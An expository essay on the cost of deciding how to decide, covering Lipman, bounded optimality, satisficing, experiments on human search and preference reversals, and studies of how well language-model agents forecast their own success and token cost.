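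### Lipman's complete set of options

Economists who assume that people choose the best way of deciding face a charge of inconsistency. If people choose acts imperfectly because thinking takes time and effort, there is no obvious reason they would choose ways of thinking perfectly. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, answers with a model in which the regress of deciding how to decide comes to an end.

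He imagines a person who can take $100 or a second payment that depends on a complicated formula, such as $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. An economist might begin with just these two options. But the person could also test whether the number is prime, so the economist adds every procedure for doing that. The person may not know how well these procedures work, so the economist adds ways of finding out, such as buying a book of algorithms, and so on.

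Lipman asks whether this can ever produce a complete set of options *O*, for which

*O* = D(U(*O*)),

where U(*O*) is the person's uncertainty about the options in *O*, and D gives all the options he has once he can act to reduce that uncertainty, including the original acts. With such a set, adding another level changes nothing.

Levels 1, 2, 3 and so on don't always cover every procedure. A procedure that performs a computation about the first level, then one about the second, continuing this way forever, belongs to none of them, because each level contains only computations about the levels below it. The levels converge if every computation has finitely many possible results, no procedure exceeds a fixed number of steps, and each computation can draw on only finitely many levels.

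When these restrictions are dropped, Lipman collects all the numbered levels into one set and starts adding again from there, as many times as necessary. He proves that this longer, "transfinite" sequence always reaches a complete set, provided there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how many levels one computation can draw on. If a computation could reveal anything at all about the person's uncertainty, there would be no complete set.

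Once the economist has a complete set of options, he can assume that the person picks whichever seems best, because the set already includes every way of thinking further. Savage had suspected that allowing for the effort of thinking would lead to paradox. Lipman's result partly answers him by showing that a model can include that effort at every level and still be consistent.

The result doesn't help the person decide. Lipman stresses that the economist, not the person, works through the sequence. The proof shows that a suitable model exists but not how to construct it, and it takes the person's perceptions as given, however mistaken they are. He also notes that no procedure can resolve uncertainty about itself. The guest may have a complete set of options and still misjudge how long the timetable will take her.

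Lipman also assumes that people always choose what seems best to them. He thinks a modeller has no alternative, but this makes "optimal" weak praise. A man who spends a week comparing toasters counts as choosing optimally if doing so seemed best to him. Lipman (1999) later showed how to derive such a person's probabilities and utilities from his preferences, even if he doesn't know everything that follows from what he knows.

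### Leaving the optimization to the designer

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by optimizing the agent's program instead of its acts or thoughts. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the best program for a machine *M* is

*l** = argmax V(*l*, *M*, **E**), over all programs *l* that *M* can run,

where V is the average utility of the results when *M* runs *l* in the set of environments **E**. The time the program takes to think affects those results, so its cost is already included.

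Such a program always exists, because a machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which can hold at most 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs. At least one of these will score best on average in tournaments against a given group of opponents, but nobody knows which one.

In simpler cases, the designer can find the best program. Suppose a mail-sorting machine has three procedures for reading an address. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time within 10 seconds, and when it arrives, the machine has to use the best answer it has.

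| Program | Average quality |
|---|---|
| Run only the 7-second procedure | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Run the 2-second procedure, then the 5-second one | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

The designer makes this comparison once. The machine then runs the two procedures in order for every letter, without calculating how long to deliberate.

A designer who doesn't know the time limits can use a program that runs the best procedure for a limit of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. On a machine four times as fast, this program's answer is at every moment at least as good as the two-procedure program's answer on the original machine. But if delay makes an answer less valuable and there is no signal that time is up, the program has no way to determine when to stop, so Russell and Subramanian have to give it an aspiration level.

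The designer still has to decide how long to look for a better program, so the regress can begin again with her. But she is in a better position than the agent because she can spread her effort over many decisions. If she works for 1,000 hours on a program that will make a million decisions, she spends an average of 3.6 seconds per decision.

Russell and Subramanian give the designer the utility function as part of the problem, so their theory doesn't explain how she should work out an option's value.

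The theory is also of little help with a single decision. If the only question a machine will ever face is whether 91 is prime, the best program prints "no" without calculating anything. The guest could apply the theory by choosing one rule for all her invitations, but it doesn't provide a way to find that rule.

### Satisficing as a stopping rule

Defenders of maximization can also try to explain satisficing as a form of maximization. Suppose Simon's seller has no deadline, but each week of waiting costs him $1,000, and he gets the same three kinds of offer. His reservation value *z* is the price at which the cost of another week equals the average gain from one more offer, so 1,000 = (18,000 − *z*) / 3 and *z* = $15,000. He should wait for an offer above $15,000. If waiting costs $2,000 a week, *z* falls to $13,000 and he should accept $14,000.

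An observer would see a man with a fixed aspiration level in both cases. On this account, satisficing is the best way to search when searching takes time, effort or money.

Simon accepts that a searcher can rationally adjust an aspiration level. If payoffs and search costs were measurable on one scale, he writes, we could speak of the optimal degree of persistence. But his central argument is that the searcher generally doesn't know these costs. Experiments can show that people search with a fixed level, but we can't tell from that alone whether they calculated it.

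The difference matters for the regress. A seller who calculates the $15,000 has to estimate how likely each offer is, and he can ask how much effort to put into the estimate. A seller who starts high and adjusts his level avoids that question, but he has no guarantee of ending up near $15,000. Russell and Subramanian make a similar complaint. They say work on satisficing helps describe how people and firms behave and has produced optimal aspiration levels for certain problems, but hasn't led to a general method for designing agents.

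### Charging for computation

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, try to put the cost of thinking directly into the utility function. Their agent chooses a program, which they represent as a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer. Leaving out the program's input, the expected utility of a program *M* is

EU(*M*) = Σ p(*s*) u(*s*, *M*'s answer in *s*, *M*'s complexity in *s*), summing over all states *s*.

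Complexity can mean running time, memory, or even how hard the program is to think of. The states include mathematically impossible ones, such as one in which 91 is prime, so that the agent can be uncertain about what it hasn't calculated.

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, give the example of a player who is asked whether a large number is prime. She gets $2 if she answers correctly, loses $1,000 if she answers incorrectly, and gets $1 if she passes. Suppose she has a program that always gives the right answer. She thinks there is a 0.8 chance that running it will cost her 30 cents and a 0.2 chance that it will cost $5. She could also pay 10 cents to learn the cost first, and run the program only if it costs 30 cents.

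| Program | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Pass | $1.00 |
| Run the test | 2 − (0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 5) = $0.76 |
| Estimate the cost first, then run the test or pass | 0.8 × 1.70 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.10 = $1.46 |

She should estimate the cost first, and the theory counts the effort of making that estimate against her, but not the effort of arriving at the 0.8 or comparing the three programs. Halpern and Pass say explicitly in *Algorithmic Rationality* that they don't count the effort of computing which machine is best. They consider this appropriate when players have enough experience to know how all the machines behave.

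In the earlier paper, they also acknowledge that calculating the probabilities and utilities takes computation. They think it would be relatively straightforward to have the programs do this work, so that it counts as part of the agent's computation. But the agent would then need to know how well these larger programs perform, and the work of finding that out would not be counted. The extension moves the uncounted work up a level without removing it, as the weaker version of the regress argument predicts.

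Even with this gap, the theory can explain behaviour that otherwise looks irrational. Suppose two jurors must make a small effort to consider each piece of evidence, and stop once they are confident enough. One starts out slightly inclined towards guilt, and the early evidence points that way, so she becomes confident and stops listening. The other keeps listening, hears stronger evidence of innocence, and reaches the opposite view. Halpern and Pass explain in a similar way why older Harvard professors, who already had health insurance, joined a new plan much less often than new professors did. Someone who is fairly happy with her plan may reasonably decide not to analyse the alternatives.

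The theory also gives value to information that only makes thinking easier. Suppose a safe with a 40-digit binary combination holds a slip of paper with a valuable secret number. Learning the first 20 digits of the combination tells a thief nothing about the secret number, so a simple calculation of the value of information gives them a value of zero. But they reduce the combinations he has to try from about a trillion to about a million. Halpern and Pass's theory can treat this as a gain because it counts each attempt against him. Similarly, a friend who tells the guest which website compares routes gives her useful information, even though she still doesn't know what the trip will cost.

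*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) also reviews models that limit how much an agent can compute instead of reducing its payoff for computing. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe act worth 0 and a risky act worth 1 in good times and −1 in bad times. Times change with a probability of 0.001 per round, and the agent gets signals about them only when it takes the risky act. It keeps a count that goes up after a strong good signal and down after a strong bad one. When the count is zero, it plays safe but occasionally tries the risky act again. With five memory states, it earns more than 0.4 per round on average, compared with an expected 0.5 for an agent that always knows whether times are good or bad. The agent never thinks about how long to think, but the experimenters had already worked out how often it should try the risky act again.

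### How far the regress reaches

The regress argument doesn't undermine expected-utility theory as a standard for judging choices, because the standard applies however the guest reached her decision. But a defender who relies on this reply can't also use the theory to determine when the guest should stop thinking.

The infinite regress argument against estimating the value of one's thoughts works only if a rational choice has to be optimal at every level. An agent can estimate the value of some thoughts and leave others to habit. Russell's Othello program used a rough method to estimate the value of each search step, without evaluating the method itself, and still beat alpha-beta search. Bratman's habits of reconsideration can also stop the regress, provided we defend them by how well they work and not by a calculation the person is supposed to have made each time.

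Satisficing can lead to the same regress as maximizing. The seller who starts at $17,000 and lowers his price by $2,000 a week hasn't examined either number. If he asks whether they are good enough, he needs another standard to judge them by, then another to judge that one, and so on. So the regress gives no reason to prefer satisficing to maximizing, and the choice between them has to depend on how well each works with the information a person actually has.

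Both the satisficer and the maximizer can go wrong by misjudging what buyers are likely to offer. The satisficer who started at $19,000 turned down $18,000 in the first week and averaged $15,333. Suppose a maximizer with the same three-week deadline wrongly believes that an offer of $26,000 is as likely as each of the other three. Working backwards from the deadline, he sets the lowest offer he will accept at $19,500 in the first week and $17,000 in the second, and he also averages $15,333. Either seller might find his mistake by checking what similar houses had sold for, but not by thinking harder about how to decide.

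## Whether people weigh the effort of working out a value

Simon meant satisficing as a description of how people choose, so experimenters can test it against its rivals. If people fit the standard theory, which makes no allowance for effort, they will pick the best option however long its value takes to work out, and they will rank options the same way however they are asked. If they weigh the effort of thinking against its benefits, they will start with the thought they expect to gain the most from for the effort, and stop when the next one isn't worth it. Satisficers will examine options one at a time and take the first that meets their standard. People who filter their options with little effort, as Bratman recommends, will never examine most of them.

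Final choices alone can't distinguish between these accounts. A woman who takes the third of ten jobs may have compared all ten or stopped at the third. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, explains that a researcher who could see which options a person looked at, and in what order, could test the accounts. A satisficer should choose the last option she examined, unless she examined them all.

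### Choosing among sums

In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) asked students at New York University to choose among amounts of money, each written in words as an arithmetic problem. A round had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each problem had three or seven additions and subtractions. The students could take as long as they liked, and they received the amounts they had chosen in two randomly drawn rounds. Twenty-two students made 657 choices.

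| Options | Missed the best, 3 operations | Missed the best, 7 operations | Average loss, 3 operations | Average loss, 7 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 24% | $0.41 | $1.69 |
| 20 | 22% | 56% | $1.10 | $4.00 |
| 40 | 29% | 65% | $2.30 | $7.12 |

Overall, participants missed the best option almost 38 percent of the time and gave up 17 percent of the money they could have had. They may have stopped before examining every option, or they may have examined them all and made arithmetic mistakes.

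To find out which, Caplin and colleagues gave the same task to 76 other students with a new payment rule. A student could change her selection at any time during two minutes, and she received the option that was selected at a randomly chosen moment, which she learned only afterwards. Her best policy was therefore to select each better option as soon as she found it. A satisficer with a standard of $12 might select $6, then $9, then $14, and stop there even though an option worth $20 was further down the screen. A student who looked at everything but calculated badly would sometimes switch from a better option to a worse one.

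The students switched to a worse option in only 10 percent of rounds. Caplin and colleagues used simulated students to test whether bad arithmetic could explain the real students' final choices. They had to assume errors so large that the simulated students switched to worse options more often than the real ones did. Even then, the simulated students missed the best of 40 difficult sums 44 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the real students.

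Students who found a large amount early stopped early, so they were not simply searching for a fixed time. A fixed standard for each type of round accounted for about 86 percent of their decisions to stop or continue when the sums were easy and 78 percent when they were hard, compared with the 50 percent expected from stopping at random.

So far this fits Simon's account, but it also fits someone who has calculated the best standard. Here that standard would be Weitzman's reservation value, which falls when inspection takes more effort. The students' standards were also lower for harder sums, but they varied with the number of options, which the reservation value doesn't. In the untimed experiment, students facing three-operation sums stopped at about $10.05 when there were 10 options and at $16.38 when there were 40.

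The values came from a known distribution with an average of about $4, so we can calculate how much effort would justify each standard. Stopping at $10.05 is best if working out one more sum takes effort worth about 32 cents, and stopping at $16.38 is best if it takes effort worth about 6 cents. The sums were equally hard, so at least one of these standards was wrong.

The students with the random payment rule should also have lowered their standards as time passed, because it became increasingly likely that the moment that determined their payment had already passed. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that the students did so, and suggest that they were following a rule of thumb from everyday life, where a longer list may be a reason to find out more about what is available.

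People paid more attention to effort when choosing the order in which to search. In another experiment, each round mixed sums of one to nine operations, and the students knew that a sum's difficulty was unrelated to its value. Under Weitzman's rule, they should start with the sums that take the least effort, because all are equally promising. Eleven of the 21 students tended to work from simple sums to complicated ones. Just over half of the 76 students worked from the top of the screen down, and they were less likely to find the best option when it was near the bottom.

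Studies using other methods have also had mixed results. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure. People chose well among the items they had seen, and their rule for when to stop searching combined features of optimal search and satisficing. Caplin and Dean, in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, report that in simple cases people adjust their attention in response to incentives as the theory of costly information predicts.

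### Looking one step ahead

People may also weigh effort against benefit but look only a short way ahead. Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues tested such a model in *Costly Information Acquisition* (2006). In it, a person treats each search as if it were her last before choosing. The model avoids the infinite regress by assuming that this rough calculation takes no effort, which the researchers admit is unrealistic.

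In their first experiment, 129 Harvard students played ten games like Weitzman's box problem. In one game, a student had a sure $1 and could pay $1 to inspect either of two projects. She could take a project only if the inspection showed it was a winner.

| | Prize if it wins | Chance of winning | Gain if this were the last inspection | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $21 | 0.09 | $0.80 | **$9.89** |
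| Likely winner | $10 | 0.76 | **$5.84** | $8.68 |

The best strategy, given by Weitzman's rule, starts with the long shot, while someone who looks one step ahead starts with the likely winner. In the five games where the two strategies start with different options, 63 percent of people's first moves matched the one-step strategy and 34 percent matched the best one. In the games where they start with the same option, 74 percent of first moves matched both strategies and about a quarter matched neither.

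The result is good evidence of what the students did, but it doesn't show that they did badly. In the game above, starting with the long shot is worth $7.11 and starting with the likely winner $7.03. In all five games, the difference is between 2 and 10 cents. A student who would have found it tiring to work out the best order had little reason to try.

The second experiment was closer to shopping. Each of 388 students saw a grid in which the eight rows stood for goods and the ten columns for their features. A good was worth the total of the ten amounts in its row. The first column was visible, and the student could uncover the other amounts one at a time. Amounts could be positive or negative, and they tended to be closer to zero in later columns. Some games had a time limit of 10 to 49 seconds. In others, the student had 25 minutes to play as many games as she liked, so spending longer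 on one game left less time for the rest.

Nobody can calculate the best strategy for this task, but Gabaix and colleagues showed that their one-step model earns at least 91 percent as much as that strategy would in the games with time limits, and at least 71 percent as much in the others. In the games with time limits, students chose the same good as the model 54 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice. When students moved to a new row, the model correctly predicted the next box they would open 37 percent of the time.

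The students were less selective than the model. They opened two or three boxes even in rows that started badly, where the model opened few. When they controlled their own time, they spent longer on the games where the model predicted more search, but their effort varied only about half as much as the model's. They also searched more. Gabaix and colleagues estimated the value of a student's time at 0.49 cents per box, based on her expected earnings. At that price the model opens about 16 boxes per game, whereas the students opened 26. The price has to fall to 0.18 cents for the model to open as many boxes as the students did.

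### Planning several steps ahead

A route is harder to evaluate than a row of boxes, because its early stages may reveal little about where it leads. Psychologists at Princeton and three other institutions studied this with a game in which people guided a cartoon spider through a web. Each spot on the web hid a gain or a loss. Players could click on a spot to see its value, but had to wait three seconds after each click. They could stop clicking and move the spider whenever they liked. The psychologists compared the players' clicks with a policy that struck the best possible balance between points won and clicks used.

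In the first version, 95 people averaged 0.92 points less per round than they could have won with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking would have won. Eighty-two percent of their clicks were on a route that looked at least as good as any other so far, which is also where the best policy usually clicks. They tended to stop once one route was well ahead of the next best, but the size of this lead influenced them less than it influences the best policy.

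A second version, with 298 people across three conditions, tested whether people could adapt. The web had four separate routes of five points each, and people had to uncover each route in order. In one condition, only the last point of a route mattered much. It was worth 20 with probability 2/3 and −40 with probability 1/3, while every other point was worth 1 or −1. The first click raises the expected payoff of the choice by only half a point, but uncovering a whole route raises it by 2/3 × 20 = 13.3 points. Similarly, checking one of the guest's two train connections was useless unless she might go on to check the other. People generally followed a route to its end before starting another, even after finding a small loss at the first point. When the large amounts were at the start of each route, they checked the first points instead.

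In a third version, 291 people could click on any point at any time. When the large amounts were at the ends, they usually looked there first. When the amounts were spread evenly, they still preferred to work forwards from the start. The best policy gave that order no priority, but they lost very little by following it.

A model that included only the value of the next click did poorly in these experiments. This need not contradict the results from Harvard, because the model that Gabaix and colleagues tested can count opening several boxes in one row as a single search, so its calculations can also extend to the end of a route. It is short-sighted because it leaves out what a person might do with the other options afterwards.

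The Princeton group inferred how tiresome each person found clicking from that person's own clicks, so someone who planned far too little would look like someone who found clicking very tiresome. Their results show that people clicked in a sensible order, but are weaker evidence of whether they clicked enough. The estimates of 0.49 and 0.18 cents per box, and of 32 and 6 cents per sum, are more direct evidence about the amount of effort. People did worse by that measure, so they seem to be better at choosing what to think about than how much to think.

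The web also made planning easier than it usually is, because every uncovered value stayed on the screen and people had 25 rounds of practice with immediate results. The guest, by contrast, has to remember the fares she has looked up, and she may never plan this trip again.

### Which options come to mind

In all these experiments, the options were already on the screen. Someone deciding what to cook has to think of some dishes first, and she can't evaluate every dish she knows. In *How we know what not to think*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed research on how people come up with options and concluded that people by default consider actions that are likely and generally valuable. They argue that this habit exists mainly because it helps people make decisions.

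Morris, Phillips and colleagues tested a more specific version in nine experiments with 3,972 people (*Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, 2021). They propose that people first think of a few options that have been good in the past, which takes almost no effort, and then work out how good each would be now.

In one experiment, 185 people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They chose a dinner, listed every dish that had come to mind, and rated each one. Of the dishes they had thought of, 66 percent were ones they generally liked more than average, but only 49 percent were better than average for someone with a sore mouth, compared with 85 percent of the dishes they chose. A follow-up suggested that whether a dish came to mind depended more on how much people liked it than on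 how often they had eaten it.

These lists rely on memory, and the experimenters couldn't know which dishes each person had failed to think of. Another design avoids the second problem by using the months of the year. People first learned that each month was worth between 1 and 12 points. Then they named a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet, a task in which the points were irrelevant. Months with high points were still somewhat more likely to come to mind, but their points then had little influence on whether people chose them. The effect was small, and it did not show up clearly when the months carried losses instead of gains.

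People also found the habit hard to suppress. When Morris and colleagues asked people which dinner they would least want, dishes they liked still came to mind, over six times as often as disliked dishes did when people were choosing the dinner they would most want.

A simulation shows that it is usually worth evaluating only a few actions that were good in the past. An agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action takes one unit, and performing one takes 25. If the agent evaluates every action, it can choose the best one but has time to act only once. If it evaluates nothing and relies on habit, it can act 41 times but often chooses badly. Unless past value perfectly predicted present value, agents did best when they evaluated between 2 and 12 of the actions that had been best in the past.

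According to Nautilus' *Why Did That Come to Mind*, a later study of over 2,000 people by Tracey Mills and Jonathan Phillips suggests that what comes to mind isn't simply what people value or encounter most often. But if past value matters even in part, a person can weigh effort carefully and still miss a good option. If the guest has always visited her friend by train, she may never think of the bus, and then she won't ask whether its timetable is worth checking.

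### Whether there is a value to find

Each of these models assumes that an option has a value for the person, which she can find with enough effort. But the psychologist Paul Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that when a choice is complex or unfamiliar, people often form their preferences as they answer, and that the question influences which preferences they form.

This differs from the constructivist reading of utility, in which a theorist constructs numbers from preferences a person already has. Slovic's claim, if correct, is a problem for that reading too, because the theorist would get different numbers by asking differently.

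His best-known evidence comes from bets. In one study, he and Sarah Lichtenstein set up a game on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with chips worth 25 cents each. One pair of bets was:

- The safer bet: an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot: a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

The safer bet and the long shot are both worth 9 chips on average, and players chose each about equally often. But when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88 percent asked more for the long shot. Even among players who had chosen the safer bet, 87 percent asked more for the long shot.

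This kind of inconsistency can lose people money. Suppose a man prefers the safer bet but prices it at 8 chips and the long shot at 12. A dealer can sell him the long shot for 12, let him exchange it for the safer bet, and buy that back for 8, leaving him 4 chips poorer with no bet. Slovic and Lichtenstein found that they could do this to some people repeatedly.

Slovic's explanation for the reversal is that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough, but when choosing, they focus more on the chance of winning. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners, which are harder to put a price on, reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent.

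The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain away preference reversals. They listed thirteen possible reasons the effect might be irrelevant to economics, including weak incentives and the fact that the experimenters were psychologists. They then designed an experiment to rule these out and still found the reversals.

Plott later defended a different answer, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*. On this view, people have stable preferences but need practice and incentives to discover them. Their answers may be confused at first but should become more stable over time.

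Market experiments give him some support. Cox and Grether, in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, still observed reversals in the first round of an auction. But Slovic acknowledges that they and another team eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

That shows that people can become consistent, but they may not do so by discovering what they wanted all along. A trader who loses money whenever her prices conflict with her choices has a reason to make them agree, and she can do that by changing either one. She may also notice that both bets pay 9 chips on average and price them accordingly, which is a discovery about the bets rather than about what she wants. A better test would start traders off with very different prices. If a trader's final price after practice depended on her first, she would seem to have constructed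 her preference, and if it didn't, she would seem to have discovered it.

The reversals don't prove that people have no stable preferences either. In a 1990 experiment by Slovic, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, only 10 percent of reversals involved circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Nearly two thirds came from people who overpriced the long shot, meaning that they preferred a sum smaller than their stated price to the bet itself. So people's choices were mostly consistent, and the prices they gave caused most of the reversals.

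Choices depend partly on how the question is asked, so they may not reveal what people want. In a question about two road-safety programmes, 67 percent of people chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same question with one figure missing, and filled it in so that the two programmes were equally good. Their answers implied that only 4 percent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. People can judge a bet by its average payoff, but they have no comparable figure for how many millions a life is worth. Slovic's account is more convincing than Plott's here, because few people get to practise such decisions.

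In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott accepts that direct tests can reject the standard theory, but says that economists keep it because no alternative "accomplishes so much".

### Tasks with a right answer

The students in New York chose among sums because anyone who wants money will prefer $14 to $9, so Caplin and colleagues could count every mistake. If the students had been choosing restaurants, switching from one to another could have been a mistake, a correction or a change of mind. When the best option is known, an experimenter can test whether people stop early, what they examine first and whether they settle for less when the work gets harder. These habits may well carry over to decisions without a right answer, because people have to stop searching in those too.

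But the experimenters also gave participants much of the information that the guest lacks. The students in New York saw a graph of how likely each value was. Those at Harvard knew each project's chance of winning, and the people guiding the spider knew which amounts might be hidden. The guest has to guess how much trouble the trip could be before she decides whether to work it out. Doing well at sums would also not show whether she has a settled preference between her friend's company and a quiet day.

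A researcher can check whether the guest's planning settled her preference only by comparing her answers with each other. Suppose that after half an hour with the timetable, she says she would rather go to the lunch than stay home, but would pay more to keep her quiet Saturday than to go. The researcher could tell that the planning had not settled the matter, but not which answer was wrong.

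## Whether AI agents can judge cost and worth before they start

Researchers can check the results of many tasks done by AI agents, whereas they cannot look up what a day with her friend is worth to the guest. For example, tests show whether a program works, and the bill shows what it cost to write. Researchers have therefore asked language models to predict their own success or spending, and compared the predictions with what happened.

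A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model writes a command, a computer carries it out, and the model receives the result before writing the next command. Providers charge for the tokens at every turn, including hidden reasoning and the growing record of earlier turns. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examines software repairs that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol completed at every reasoning setting. Each repair took an average of 14.7 turns and cost $0.27 at low effort, compared with 28.4 turns and $1.24 at the highest effort tested.

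An agent doesn't know at the start how many turns a task will take, and it may fail after paying for all of them. Suppose a success is worth $10, a failure does $4 of damage, and an attempt costs $1. The agent should try if its chance of success *p* satisfies 10*p* − 4(1 − *p*) > 1, so *p* has to be above about 0.36. If its real chance is 0.3, it should decline. It might accept because it wrongly puts the chance at 0.6, an error that better information could help correct. It might also estimate 0.3 correctly and accept anyway, in which case better information wouldn't help because the error is in how it uses the estimate.

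### Forecasting success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and separately had them try the tasks. Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, but most predicted better than chance which ones they would solve.

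A model can be good at ranking tasks and bad at predicting its overall success. If it gives a 0.9 chance of success to every task it will solve and 0.8 to every task it will fail, its estimates rank the tasks perfectly but predict far too many successes. More capable Claude models did better at both, while the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning for this test, because a model that reasons can solve the whole task before forecasting. The guest has the same difficulty, since the surest way to learn how much trouble the trip would be is to plan it.

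They then offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one. On average, half the tasks were ones every model had solved before, and half were ones every model had failed. A model that accepted everything would break even, and one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract offered. The experiment covered all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks, and the models could see their earlier results.

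GPT 4.1 learned almost nothing from its failures, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of what it was offered, and its profit rose. It had not improved at predicting which tasks it could solve, but it already ranked them better than chance, so it could make money just by turning down the ones it rated lowest.

Experience within a single task helped less. Ten models worked on 499 software repairs and gave a new forecast of success after every command. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they eventually solved, but they also gained confidence slowly on tasks they eventually failed. Models that could reason before acting made no better forecasts than the others.

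### Whether the choices fit the forecasts

The models' decisions about the contracts were much better than their forecasts. For each amount of money a model had won or lost so far, Barkan and colleagues looked for a forecast threshold above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These thresholds correctly sorted nearly all of each model's decisions.

They also derived a utility function for each model, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern would have done. A model whose forecast equals its threshold *t* should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

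*t* u(*w* + 1) + (1 − *t*) u(*w* − 1) = u(*w*),

where *w* is its profit so far in dollars. If a model that has won nothing yet uses a threshold of 0.75, losing a dollar lowers its utility by three times as much as winning one raises it. Every model turned out to be averse to risk, and every model's utility rose with its profit.

The rising utilities are weak evidence of rationality, though, because the method could not have produced anything else. Rearranging the equation gives

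u(*w* + 1) − u(*w*) = ((1 − *t*) / *t*) × (u(*w*) − u(*w* − 1)),

and the factor (1 − *t*) / *t* is positive for any threshold between 0 and 1. The evidence that the models chose sensibly is that they kept to their thresholds.

The models may not have been averse to risk. If a model's tasks succeed only half the time when it forecasts a 0.8 chance of success, it should treat that forecast as 0.5, even if it isn't averse to losses. Its choices look the same whether it is averse to losses or discounts its own forecasts. The instructions also told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about.

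The thresholds did little harm, whatever the reason for them. Accurate forecasts would have been close to 1 for the tasks all models had solved and close to 0 for the others. Any threshold well between 0 and 1 would then have earned nearly the full 50 cents per contract, so the models lost money because of their estimates. A defender of expected-utility theory could point out that, given a probability and a payoff, the models did roughly what the theory recommends. But the theory could not supply the probability.

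### Forecasting cost

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five newer models how much of a budget they would still need. The models played Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), answered questions that required several searches, repaired software, and managed a simulated warehouse for 24 weeks. The budget was money, time and storage space in the warehouse task, and mainly tokens in the others.

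Lin and colleagues first recorded each model doing the task with no limit. They then replayed the recording to the same model, stopping after each turn to ask for lower and upper bounds on the remaining cost, or a statement that the task was now impossible. This kept the cost of forecasting separate from the cost of the work.

| Model | Software tasks solved | Forecast ranges containing the true cost, software | Tokens saved on failed runs by stopping early, all tasks |
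|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 30.3% | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 22.3% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 44.3% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.3% | 6.5% | 38.8% |

The model that was best at repairing software was not the best at forecasting the cost of a repair. Even GPT-5.2's ranges missed the true cost more than half the time. When the models missed, they guessed too low more often than too high in all four kinds of task.

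An agent that decides by comparing an option's benefit with bounds on its cost would do badly with these ranges. The traveller could safely accept the office lunch when its benefit exceeded her upper bound on its cost, because her bounds were certain to contain the true cost. If an agent's upper bound is usually too low, it will accept many tasks that cost more than they are worth, and narrowing the range will only make it more confident.

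The models were also slow to recognize failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task possible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. Their forecasts became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run.

Stopping a run the first time the model called the task impossible would still have saved between 28 and 64 percent of the tokens used in failed runs. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because the models sometimes gave up on tasks they would have completed. Whether stopping early is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and fails 40 of them, at $1 per failed run. If stopping early saves 64 percent of the $40 spent on failures, or $25.60, but loses 4.2 successes, it is worthwhile only when a success is worth less than about $6, so a company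 that values each repair at $100 would do better to let the agent continue.

Lin and colleagues further trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples from Sokoban, which raised its accuracy in predicting whether it would finish a puzzle from 25.5 to about 90 percent. They conclude that the model already had this ability and only needed to learn how to express it, which may be too generous. When most attempts fail, a model can be accurate by usually predicting failure, and even the larger Qwen3 235B solved only 7 percent of its Sokoban puzzles. Another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 79 percent accuracy after training, but none of its predicted ranges contained the true cost.

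Training improved the ranges less. After a second stage that rewarded good forecasts, 47 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's ranges contained the true cost, up from 10.5 percent. Models that had learned to forecast one kind of task also kept only 17 to 36 percent of their score on another.

### Trying cheaply first

An agent doesn't need a forecast if it can try a task with little effort and find out whether it succeeded. Sun and colleagues tested this with the effort setting that controls how much many models now reason. Users have to choose a setting before they know how hard the task is. Even when the model succeeds, they can't tell whether a lower setting would have been enough.

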